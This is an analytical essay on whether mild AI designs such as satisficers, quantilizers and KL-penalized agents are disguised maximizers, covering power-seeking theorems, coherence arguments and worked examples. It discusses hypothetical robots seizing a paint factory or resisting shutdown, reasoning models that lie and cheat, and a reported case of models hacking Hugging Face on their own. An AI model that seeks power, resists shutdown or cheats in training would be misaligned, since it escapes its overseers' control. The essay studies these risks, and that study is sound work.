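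### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

The choice of domain also affects what the charge of maximization implies about danger. Turner and colleagues asked whether optimal agents tend to seek power whatever their goals are. They used rewards on states and defined the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

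Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward of the state it is already in, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can settle either where it is or in one neighboring state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

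One way to find out what most reward functions favor is to permute a reward function, so that the same rewards go to different states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favor it as favor the alternative.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in room A or room B. It maximizes its long-run average reward, and "off", A and B have three different rewards. There are six ways to assign the three rewards, and "off" gets the highest in two of them, so the robot stays on in the other four. If there were a thousand rooms, switching off would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

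Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind for environments with suitable symmetries. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. For most reward functions on the game's states, an agent that maximizes average reward should avoid being eaten by a ghost right away, even though few of those functions resemble the game's own score.

This isn't true by definition. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. For most reward functions, going to the more powerful state would be a detour.

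The tendency to stay on depends on what utility ranges over. Suppose the robot acts for four steps. At the first step it switches off or carries on. If it is on, it enters room A or room B at each of the next three steps. If it is off, its camera shows nothing, but its program still issues one of two commands at each step, with no effect. Assign different utilities to all the possible results and permute them at random. Every result is then equally likely to come out on top, so it is enough to count them:

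| What utility depends on | Results if off | Results if on | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Sequence of observations | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Full history, including commands | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

If utility depends on the sequence of observations, the robot has a stronger tendency to stay on than if only the final state matters. If utility also depends on the robot's commands, the tendency disappears. For every utility function that makes staying on best, swapping the utilities of the eight histories after "off" with those of the eight after "on" gives a utility function that makes switching off best. This assumes that the record continues after the shutdown. If it stopped there, switching off would again lead to only one history, while staying on would lead to eight.

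A critic therefore can't use the indicator function to show that an agent is a maximizer and then cite Turner and colleagues to predict that it will resist being switched off. The indicator function needs a domain that includes the agent's own actions, but Turner and colleagues' results are about rewards on states. There may be reasons to expect training to produce agents that care about outcomes in the world, but the critic has to give those reasons separately.

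### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

Even for rewards on states, one can object that developers don't choose goals at random. Most permutations of a car-painting robot's rewards would produce goals that nobody would train it to pursue. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every permutation equal weight, although some are more likely in practice and designers usually try to write a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

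Assuming only that simple goals are more likely doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't show that most of the probability lies with goals that favor staying on. Swapping two rewards can turn a reward function that favors shutdown into one that favors staying on, but the new function needs extra code to carry out the swap. That code has to identify which states to swap, which may require a description of the environment. In a complex environment, the swapped function could therefore be much less likely than the original.

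The theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Trained agents are rarely optimal, and an agent's goal, if it has one, need not match the reward function used to train it. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. In a follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and show that similar tendencies arise whenever a decision process is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its target can redirect it to different results. Many processes have this property, including some that are far from optimal. But the argument still relies on counting possible targets, so one can still object that developers don't pick targets at random.

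Philosophers have also examined how much these theorems can predict. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, asks what they show about how likely AI is to threaten humanity's existence soon. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals is at least partly true, but may be of limited use for prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, if a robot had to choose between more money and more computers, each could be better for some goals, so knowing that it seeks power wouldn't tell us which it will take.

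## Deciding what coherence arguments add

The theorems on power-seeking concern agents that rank states of the world, so a critic of a mild design still has to explain why the agent would be, or become, one. Many people have looked for that explanation in coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent gives up something it wants whenever its choices can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. People call an agent *coherent* if its preferences fit some utility function. If the arguments covered mild agents, a mild agent would always have a reason to turn itself into a maximizer, and its builders might have the same reason to change it.

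### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Most of these arguments rely on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that compares *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. For the painting robot, using the spray gun is a lottery with an 80% chance of a clean coat and a 20% chance of a half-painted car.

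Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, L ≻ M if it likes L strictly more, and L ~ M if it is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness:* for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- *Transitivity:* if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity:* if L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p strictly between 0 and 1.
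- *Independence:* L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M exactly when E[u | L] ≥ E[u | M].

The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a.

Continuity lets us measure utility. Suppose a clean coat has utility 1 and a half-painted car 0.2, and we want to find the utility of a streaky coat. We look for the gamble between the other two that the robot ranks equal to a guaranteed streaky coat. If that gamble gives a 62.5% chance of the clean coat, the streaky coat has utility 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.7.

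Independence is the axiom that people are best known for breaking. The economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and here many of the same people take the $5 million gamble. The first answer requires

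0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing),

and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function on amounts of money fits both.

Shah describes the theorem as a way to write down a choice procedure compactly. With 100 outcomes and no axioms, we would have to record the agent's choice for each of 4,950 pairs. Transitivity reduces the record to a ranking of 100 items. Adding lotteries makes the number of pairs infinite, but the four axioms reduce the record to 100 numbers. The axioms don't specify the numbers, what counts as an outcome, or what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom.

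### Paying three cents for the same apple

The claim that breaking an axiom is costly comes from a different kind of argument, the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. A trader offers to swap the agent's apple for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple, charging a penny each time. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new fruit. It ends the round with the apple it started with and three cents less, so a hundred rounds cost it three dollars.

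As with the traveler's circular choices, no utility function over the three options fits these preferences. AI Impacts adds the assumptions that the agent prefers any fruit to none and that money can buy fruit, which make the loss a loss by the agent's own standards. Without assumptions like these, we couldn't object to an agent that didn't mind having fewer pennies.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky builds a general case from examples like this. In one, a hospital spends $1 million on an operation that saves one patient and turns down a $100,000 treatment that would save another. It could save ten people for the same money by moving it to treatments of the second kind. If no such move is available, the hospital's decisions fit a single price per life, even if its managers dislike the idea of pricing lives. Yudkowsky concludes that if a person's trades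 never waste any of the things they want, we can describe those trades with consistent utilities. He doesn't try to prove what anyone should want, so the person may prefer one particular apple to all others.

### Preferences with gaps

Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, and it is much harder to find an equally good money pump for agents that violate the other axioms. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, although the AI safety literature commonly claims that such theorems exist. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better by the agent's own preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to a utility function but doesn't involve losses. Thornley also examines the other candidates,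 including Savage's theorem and *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, and concludes that none of them supports the claim.

Thornley questions the completeness axiom. Suppose a car owner prefers a matte finish with free waxing to a matte finish without it, but has no preference between a glossy finish and either of them. The owner has no fixed way to trade off gloss against matte, which is different from being indifferent. An owner who was indifferent between glossy and each kind of matte would, by transitivity, also have to be indifferent between the two kinds of matte.

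A trader could exploit this owner by swapping the waxed matte finish for glossy, and then glossy for plain matte, so that the owner loses the waxing for nothing. The owner can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Since they gave up waxed matte, they refuse plain matte and keep the glossy finish. Someone who follows this rule can have gaps in their preferences and still avoid the loss. They have to remember their earlier choices, because whether they accept an option depends on what they have turned down before.

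The continuity axiom has a similar gap. A robot might compare plans first by the probability that they injure someone, and use paint quality only to break ties. It satisfies the other three axioms, but no gamble between a clean coat and an injury is exactly as good as a streaky coat, however small the chance of injury. Its ranking has no cycles, so nobody can lead it around one. It will accept a much worse coat for a slightly lower risk, but the robot ranks that as an improvement.

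Part of the discussion that followed was about what the term "coherence theorem" should cover. Thornley answered in *There are no coherence theorems* that the definition doesn't matter, because the claim about dominated strategies is false whatever it is called.

The case for coherence arguments is stronger under uncertainty. Suppose a robot judges paint jobs by durability and looks, and refuses any swap that makes either one worse. On half of all days it can gain 3 points of durability by giving up 1 point of looks, and on the other half it can gain 3 points of looks by giving up 1 point of durability. It refuses both swaps, although accepting both would gain it an average of 1 point a day on each measure. More generally, if an agent can randomize over its policies, then any policy that no other policy beats on both measures maximizes some weighted sum of the two.

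This does push an agent toward filling the gaps, but only if the agent wants as much as possible of both measures, faces many such choices and picks its policy in advance. A robot that only wants looks and durability to be adequate has no reason to make the swaps if both already are.

### Consistent preferences about what?

An agent can satisfy all the axioms without being goal-directed, because the axioms apply to whatever it treats as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, the indicator function fits any deterministic policy. What looks like a money pump may then be harmless. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may just have wanted to spend time in Paris.

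The argument Shah had in mind assumes that people will build superintelligent machines. It infers that such machines will be rational and so satisfy the axioms, that they will therefore maximize expected utility, and that they will seek resources and resist shutdown, since these help with nearly any goal. The gap is in the last step. Shah asks what would happen in a world without chance, where the machine could predict everything exactly. The danger from a powerful AI ought to be about the same there. But without uncertainty, most of the axioms no longer matter, and it would be strange if we could deduce a takeover from the only remaining requirement, that the machine's preferences aren't circular.

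Yudkowsky may never have meant the longer chain of argument. One reviewer of Shah's essay reads the coherence argument as the conditional claim that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model for it. Shah accepts that version and also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, though for reasons to do with people and training rather than a theorem.

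Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Shah replied that an earlier essay in the same series had already considered and argued against Fernandez's reading of goal-directedness. Fernandez's complaint has some merit, since people who call an agent a maximizer usually have an informative utility function in mind, but the axioms don't specify that function.

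### Coherence as a pressure

Grace thinks Shah's argument proves less than people assume. It shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, but coherence can still make some behaviors much more likely than others. And an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can rationalize its behavior. Coherence depends on how that behavior fits the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

Grace argues that a machine can have conflicting parts even if its behavior so far would fit some utility function. For comparison, imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the view. The other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are parked, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the disagreement.

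Grace's more practical example is a shopping assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. The assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it just prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, then it and the people who made it have a reason to change how it weighs them.

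Grace describes three ways such a pressure could act: the agent may reform itself, its makers may correct it, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. Grace also expects the reforms to go in a particular direction. For example, an agent that will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a rate of about twelve, and very unlikely to develop a preference for one exact sequence of red and blue trades. The settled agent wastes less, so it pushes harder toward what it already wanted, which on average makes it more goal-directed.

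The strength of this pressure is a separate question. According to AI Impacts, an inconsistent agent changes on its own only if it notices the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, and it can alter its preferences. It also has to treat the loss as the problem. An agent that has made three trades, each of which it considers good, might conclude that losing three cents was good too. Grace notes that humans still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although machines may change much faster than we did. A reader of Grace added that people usually pursue several goals at once and settle for less than the maximum of each. Any pressure from coherence toward single-minded maximization has had little effect on humans.

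Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. In their exchange under the essay, Grace distinguished agents that *weakly* have goals, in that a drive toward some outcome sometimes affects what they do, from agents that *strongly* have goals and pursue them consistently. Both accept that coherence gives the first kind a reason to become the second. Shah questions whether intelligence alone makes a machine even weakly have goals. Shah wasn't sure that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything, and thought that a superintelligent expert system might not either. Grace agreed that machines with no goals probably face no pressure to become goal-directed, and neither claimed to know how strong that pressure is for other machines.

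Richard Ngo's more basic objection is that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real machine to be a coherent maximizer. If we infer the utility function from the machine's behavior, every machine qualifies. Grace appeals to preferences inside the machine, but Ngo replies that a footnote explains these preferences as a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, which again describes behavior. He compares utility to health points in video games. We can prove theorems about health points, and they clearly relate to health, but a person doesn't contain a number that drops to zero at death.

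Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance if someone proved that a doctor deciding which patients to treat first should act as though each had a stock of health points. Ngo agreed about the doctor, but thought the idea wouldn't help an engineer trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because health points aren't defined at the level of cells and tissues.

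How much Ngo's objection matters depends on the system's design. A quantilizer written as an explicit program has a scoring function in its code, so a critic can ask whether the program's choices needlessly lose score. If a neural network learned to paint cars from examples, the critic first has to find something in it that functions as a preference. Until then, the claim that the network has a reason to become a maximizer has no clear meaning.

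### Whether training selects for caring about outcomes

The debate resumed in 2026, when Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Shah's essay that the objection about histories misses how the coherence argument works. Reinforcement learning usually scores a policy on what happens later. A policy that runs in circles arrives at the same place with fewer resources, so it scores lower and training removes it. Yudkowsky thinks evolution did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. A strong preference for a history full of circular trades is logically possible, but training in almost any environment would eliminate it.

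Yudkowsky's example was a recent security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models were responsible. Yudkowsky thinks models with arbitrary preferences about each local step would have been too incoherent to break in. That seems right, because a long attack requires many steps that serve the same end. But we can't infer from one successful attack how a model ranks outcomes in other situations, or whether it would keep going after it had done well enough.

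A reply in the same thread divides the argument in two. The first part is that the agent cares about outcomes, for a reason that still has to be given. The second is that a very capable agent of that kind will do dangerous things, such as gathering power. Shah argued that the second part isn't enough on its own. The respondent uses Yudkowsky's account of training to support the first part, and expects powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes. But this is a forecast about what developers will do, so unlike a theorem, it could turn out to be false.

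Some of the thread was a disagreement about terminology. Another participant held that "coherence arguments" had always meant a broad family that includes the argument from training, so Shah's title was misleading. The respondent thought the name applied only to the second part. Whoever is right, a critic who relies on Yudkowsky's version has to look at how a particular agent was trained, which isn't necessary to apply an axiom.

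The two also disagreed about an imaginary classroom. The respondent described high-school students trading on a pretend stock market who don't care how much pretend money they end up with, but love to make prices show funny numbers such as 666. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. The other participant answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving traders with consistent strategies to set the prices. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on whether traders need money to keep trading. If the teacher hands out fresh money every morning, these students can carry on all year. Similarly, an inconsistent or unambitious AI system loses influence only if that influence depends on the resources it wastes.

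An older exchange in the comments under Shah's essay shows how narrow trained consistency can be. One reader noted that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to free memory for a deeper search. Another described how a program that learns from its results might come to do this by accident. Training could favor searching very widely early in the game because this leads to better play later. The wide search would fill the memory, the operating system would kill other programs to make room, and the chess program would then have more memory to work with. This could happen even if the chess program had no information about the other programs. So training on results can select for a harmful side effect in an agent whose only goal is to win at chess, and an agent can be highly consistent about chess positions without having any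 preferences about the computer.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) considers the strongest form of the argument from training, which is that training favors models with high reward, and the models with the highest reward would be those that explicitly and single-mindedly pursue it, so better training should bring us closer to them. Byrnes thinks this danger is real but depends on the training method. It is greatest if rewards depend only on what the agent does and what results from it. Byrnes suspects that the human brain builds compassion and respect for norms with a different kind of reward, and is trying to work out how a machine could have such rewards.

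Language models are a harder case because their training begins with imitation. Byrnes gives rough, partly invented numbers for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. With random initial settings, the chance might be 10⁻⁵⁰. It might rise to 0.1% after the model learns to predict human text, 1% after training on human or AI ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. On these numbers, nearly all of the improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from imitation. Such a model would then have inherited most of its habits from people, including stopping when a job is done.

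The last step grades outcomes, and Byrnes expects it to erode what imitation provided, because it rewards success by any means. Byrnes cites heavy users who found that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. That fits Yudkowsky's account, but the evidence is informal, and Byrnes notes that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. A model may learn from such tasks that cheating works without acquiring consistent preferences about the world. To find out whether outcome-graded training makes a model more coherent, one would have to compare its choices before and after that stage, on questions the training didn't cover.

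### What counts against a satisficer or a quantilizer

A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, the satisficer's current plan has an expected utility of 0.99, and each penny is worth 0.001. A trader offers it the same plan for a penny. Paying would leave it at 0.989, which is still acceptable, so it might agree, and might agree again the next time. If it keeps agreeing, it reaches 0.95 after 40 pennies and refuses the next offer. This is a limited money pump, and it counts against the design because the satisficer has paid 40 cents for nothing.

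The repair doesn't require maximization. A satisficer that keeps its current plan unless that plan falls below the threshold never pays the first penny, and it still doesn't search for anything better than 0.99. It passes up a plan worth 0.999 if there is one, and someone who thinks the utility function captures everything the agent wants will call that a loss too. But if that plan gets its extra score from a glitch, the agent's owners lose nothing when the agent ignores it.

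A *quantilizer* starts from the probabilities with which a trusted source, such as a human worker, would choose each option, and picks at random from the best fraction q of that distribution. If q is one tenth and the worker would refuse a pointless trade at least one time in ten, refusals fill the best tenth and the quantilizer always refuses. So even a worker who accepts nine in ten pointless trades is enough to protect it from the fruit trader.

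A quantilizer still gives up some score. If the worker is equally likely to choose any of four plans, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, a quantilizer with q set to one half picks one of the best two at random and averages 0.85, while a maximizer gets 0.9. The coherence argument correctly shows that the quantilizer isn't maximizing the score, as its designers said. To turn this into an objection, the critic would need to show that the missing 0.05 is worth having and doesn't come from a mistake in the score.

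Yudkowsky's argument from training is a more serious threat to both designs. If developers take a network that behaves like this quantilizer and train it further on the raw score, each round will make the plan worth 0.9 a little more likely, until the network chooses it nearly every time. A network that has learned to satisfice faces the same pressure if its reward keeps rising above the threshold. A reward that is flat above the threshold removes most of that pressure. As with the capped pink-car goal, a success rate of 0.9999 still beats one of 0.999, but the two policies get different grades in only about nine of every 10,000 runs, which provides little signal favoring the better one. If the developers write the random draw or the threshold into ordinary code outside the network, training can't change that rule, although it can still change what the network feeds into the rule.

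A company whose agents stop at good enough may lose customers to a competitor whose agents don't, and may respond by raising the threshold or shrinking q. This is a reason to doubt that a mild design will stay in use, but it isn't evidence that the design was a maximizer all along. The agent might also make itself less mild or build a less mild successor, which is the problem of reflective stability.

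Yudkowsky, too, has allowed for exceptions to his argument that sufficiently optimized agents should look coherent to us. He noted that a powerful system might not look coherent if its builders ran a fixed set of algorithms on a great deal of hardware and kept it from improving itself or creating other agents.

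## Rewriting mild designs as maximizers

A critic who calls a mild design a disguised maximizer should be able to write down what it maximizes. One can do this exactly for four well-known designs, and the resulting objectives are much more informative about the agent than the indicator function is.

A robot's owner has asked it for one pink car. As before, utility is 1 for a pink car and 0 otherwise, so a plan's expected utility is its chance of success. The robot has five plans. Plan A is to leave the job to a colleague who may forget. B is a quick coat with a brush, C is a careful coat, and D adds spare equipment and repeated checks. Plan E is to seize the paint factory so that nothing can interrupt the robot's supply. The base probability γ of each plan is how often a human painter would choose it. The example uses 1 in 10,000 for plan E, which is surely too high but keeps the numbers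 readable.

| Plan | Chance of success | Base probability γ | Effort | Score with effort penalty | Satisficer accepts | Quantilizer's probability | KL agent's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 | no | 0 | 0.0055 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.89 | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.97 | yes | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.999 | 0.0099 | 5 | 0.949 | yes | 0.099 | 0.027 |
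| E | 0.999999 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | −9.0 | yes | 0.001 | 0.00027 |

The last four columns are for an agent penalized 0.01 per unit of effort, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95, a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and an agent penalized for departing from γ. A plain maximizer picks E because E's chance of success is 0.000999 higher than D's.

### Charging for effort

The simplest of these designs subtracts a cost from the utility. The agent maximizes

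E[U] − λc,

where c is the plan's effort and λ is the price of a unit of effort. At λ = 0.01, C scores 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 and beats D, while E's effort costs ten times as much as a pink car is worth. The designer doesn't have to get the price exactly right, since C stays best for any λ between 0.003 and 0.09. The robot seizes the factory only if λ falls below about one millionth.

This agent is a maximizer, because its objective is an ordinary expected utility if the description of an outcome includes the effort that went into it. So the critic's charge is true, but it doesn't follow that the robot will seize anything.

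Thinking takes effort too, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time (Russell and Subramanian, 1995). Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had earlier worked out a rule for when a program should stop deliberating and act, which Liu summarizes in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999). The value of a computation is how much it improves the agent's choice, minus the utility lost to the delay. An ideal program keeps performing the computation with the highest expected value until all the remaining ones have negative values, then takes the action that currently looks best.

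*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* uses a slot machine to show how such a rule can make a maximizer behave like a satisficer. For a fee, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but cashes in only the best one. Suppose a ticket pays its face value and the best one so far shows x. One more ticket then raises the payoff by (1 − x)²/2 on average, so it's worth buying only if the fee is lower than that. With a fee of 0.00125, the player should stop at the first ticket that shows at least 0.95, which takes 20 tickets on average. An observer would see a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95, although the player is maximizing winnings minus fees. An agent that pays for computing time to find and evaluate each new plan faces much the same choice.

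Comparing the next step's benefit with the loss from taking it works for tickets, but it can fail when one step isn't enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the robot rates its brush at 0.7 and its spray gun at 0.5. One simulation would move the gun's rating to 0.65 or 0.35 with equal probability, and after a good result another would move it to 0.8 or 0.5. The first simulation can't make the gun look better than the brush, so a robot that treats each computation as its last won't run any. But there is a one in four chance that the gun turns out to be better by 0.1, so simulating is worthwhile if the loss from each simulation is less than about 0.017.

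In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove that whenever the one-step rule continues, the optimal rule does too, so the one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step rule's assumption is untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello used the rule to beat a standard search program soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

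Penalizing an agent for each computation makes very long deliberation unlikely, but it doesn't limit the length of any single run. Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.01, the average can't exceed 100. Individual runs can go far beyond the average, however. In one of their examples, the agent keeps simulating for as long as simulated successes and failures cancel out, so the total penalty may exceed what the decision is worth.

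Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses Russell and Wefald's measure of a computation's value, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies their weighing of costs and benefits to AI agents that operate computers. A real model may not follow the formula closely, though. A model that maximized points minus costs would respond strongly to point values, but *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models respond only weakly to them when dividing a shared budget of tokens, the units of text they produce.

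The design's weak point is still the measurement of effort, as it was for the agent that builds a second AI to do its optimizing. If such a helper seizes the factory and the robot records only 2 units of effort, E scores 0.98 and beats C. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that a penalty on thinking may protect itself to some extent, because a penalized agent takes the first plan that is good enough and is less likely to discover how to avoid the penalty. But after one such discovery, the agent escapes the penalty and goes back to full maximization. If the chance of discovery is 1% at every step, the chance of at least one discovery over 100 steps is 63%.

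### Accepting any plan above a threshold

A satisficer with threshold θ maximizes

V(plan) = 1 if E[U | plan] ≥ θ, and V(plan) = 0 otherwise.

At θ = 0.95, V is 1 for C, D and E. This correctly predicts that the robot won't choose A or B, but the three remaining plans tie. Whether the robot seizes the factory therefore depends on how it picks among them, which V doesn't describe.

If the robot checks plans in order of effort and takes the first that passes, it chooses C. If it starts with the plan that has the highest expected utility, it chooses E, as a maximizer would, so its choice doesn't distinguish it from one. If it draws plans at random from γ until one passes, it chooses E one time in 2,000. This last procedure also makes it a quantilizer with q = 0.2, since C, D and E together make up the best fifth of the base distribution.

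The robot does need less information than a maximizer. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) observes that an agent can tell whether a plan is good enough by looking at that plan alone, but has to compare it with all the others to show that it's the best. A satisficer can therefore stop before it has thought of the factory, though it isn't required to.

V also doesn't work like an ordinary utility function if the robot may randomize. Arbital points out that a satisficer will accept a mixture of a good policy with a small chance of a terrible one. In the example, a lottery that gives D 91% of the time and A 9% of the time succeeds with probability 0.954, so the satisficer accepts it. If V were an ordinary utility function over plans, the lottery would be worth only 0.91, and the robot would prefer to get D with certainty. So a satisficer that randomizes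 maximizes a function of its expected utility, not the expected value of a function.

### Penalizing departures from the base distribution

Some designs randomize on purpose, so their objectives have to refer to the whole list π of probabilities with which the agent chooses its plans. KL divergence measures how far π is from γ:

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/γ(x)),

where the sum runs over all plans x. It is 0 if π and γ are the same and positive if they differ. A KL agent maximizes

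J(π) = E[U] − (1/β) KL(π‖γ),

so a larger β makes departures cheaper. To find the best π, put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = (1/β) Σ π(x) ln(γ(x) exp(βU(x)) / π(x)).

Now let Z be the sum of γ(x) exp(βU(x)) over all plans, and let π*(x) = γ(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* gives

J(π) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π*).

The agent can't affect the first term. The second is never positive and is 0 only if π = π*, so π* is the only optimum. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive this result from assumptions about the resources needed to process information, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses nearly the same algebra for AI agents.

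With β = 10, the robot chooses B half the time and C 47% of the time. It chooses E with probability 0.00027, which is 2.7 times the human rate. As β approaches 0, the robot imitates the human painter, and as β grows without limit, it becomes the plain maximizer. The shift toward maximizing is slow in this example because E is only slightly better than D. E doesn't become more likely than D until β reaches about 4,600.

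Developers have widely used this objective to train language models on human ratings. It rewards the model for text that people would rate highly and penalizes it for drifting away from the original model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain why the penalty is needed. A model that maximized reward alone would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They suggest reading the formula for π* as a belief update, with γ as the starting point and exp(βU) as the evidence.

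One can still write J as an expected reward, by giving plan x the reward

U(x) − (1/β) ln(π(x)/γ(x)).

But this reward depends on the agent's own probabilities. Korbak and colleagues say that describing the training as reward maximization is "just a redescription of it that happens to be correct" for one choice of reward, and doesn't explain why anyone would choose that reward.

The pink car example shows how little the redescription can explain. At the optimum, all five plans earn the same adjusted reward, about 0.90. If we fixed the rewards at these values, we would again have a constant utility function, and an ordinary maximizer would have no reason to prefer painting the car carefully to seizing the factory.

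A fixed penalty for unusual plans would not have the same effect either. If the robot maximized U(x) + (1/β) ln γ(x), which leaves out its own probabilities, B would score 0.83 and C 0.82, so it would always choose B. The KL agent spreads its choices because a plan's score falls as the agent makes that plan more likely.

### Capping the probability of each plan

A quantilizer maximizes E[U] subject to the condition that, for every plan x,

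π(x) ≤ γ(x)/q.

With q = 0.1, the robot may choose each plan at most ten times as often as the human painter would. This caps the probability of E at 0.001 and of D at 0.099. The caps on the other plans are above 1, so they have no effect. The robot does best by giving each plan as much probability as its cap allows, starting with the best plan, so E gets 0.001, D gets 0.099 and C gets the remaining 0.90. Any other distribution gives probability to a worse plan while a better one is below its cap, so shifting some probability to the better plan would improve it. The result is the same as drawing from the best tenth of γ, in which E and D take up 0.01 and C fills the remaining 0.09.

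*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of the paper in which Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers, reports that they are optimal among strategies that keep expected cost within a fixed multiple of what γ would incur. Arbital makes the related remark that a quantilizer corresponds to a maximizer facing an adversary. Suppose the adversary can attach hidden costs to any plans, as long as the average cost under γ stays within some limit. It does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the plan whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to γ. An agent that maximizes its worst-case result therefore has to keep that factor down, and it does this best by quantilizing with a suitable q. The critic may fairly call this maximization, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid plans that people rarely choose, which is the opposite of what the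 critic meant to show.

### What these objectives add to the indicator function

Ortega and colleagues accept that one can engineer an objective for any policy, but they think describing a policy by its objective explains more than listing its actions, because the objective includes a preference that accounts for the choice. The four objectives include such a preference, while the indicator function only restates the list of actions.

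Each of these descriptions fits on a line or two and uses only information available before the robot acts. The designer chose the utility function, the threshold and the effort penalty, and γ comes from human painters. The robot's behavior can therefore prove the description wrong. If a critic says that the robot's penalty is 0.01 per unit of effort and the robot then chooses D, the critic was wrong about the penalty, the effort or the objective.

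Unlike the indicator function, the objectives also predict second choices. Suppose the careful coat becomes impossible and we rescale γ over the remaining plans. The penalty agent switches to D, which is more thorough. The quantilizer chooses B, which is less thorough, with probability 0.88, and the KL agent chooses B with probability 0.94. The satisficer accepts D or E.

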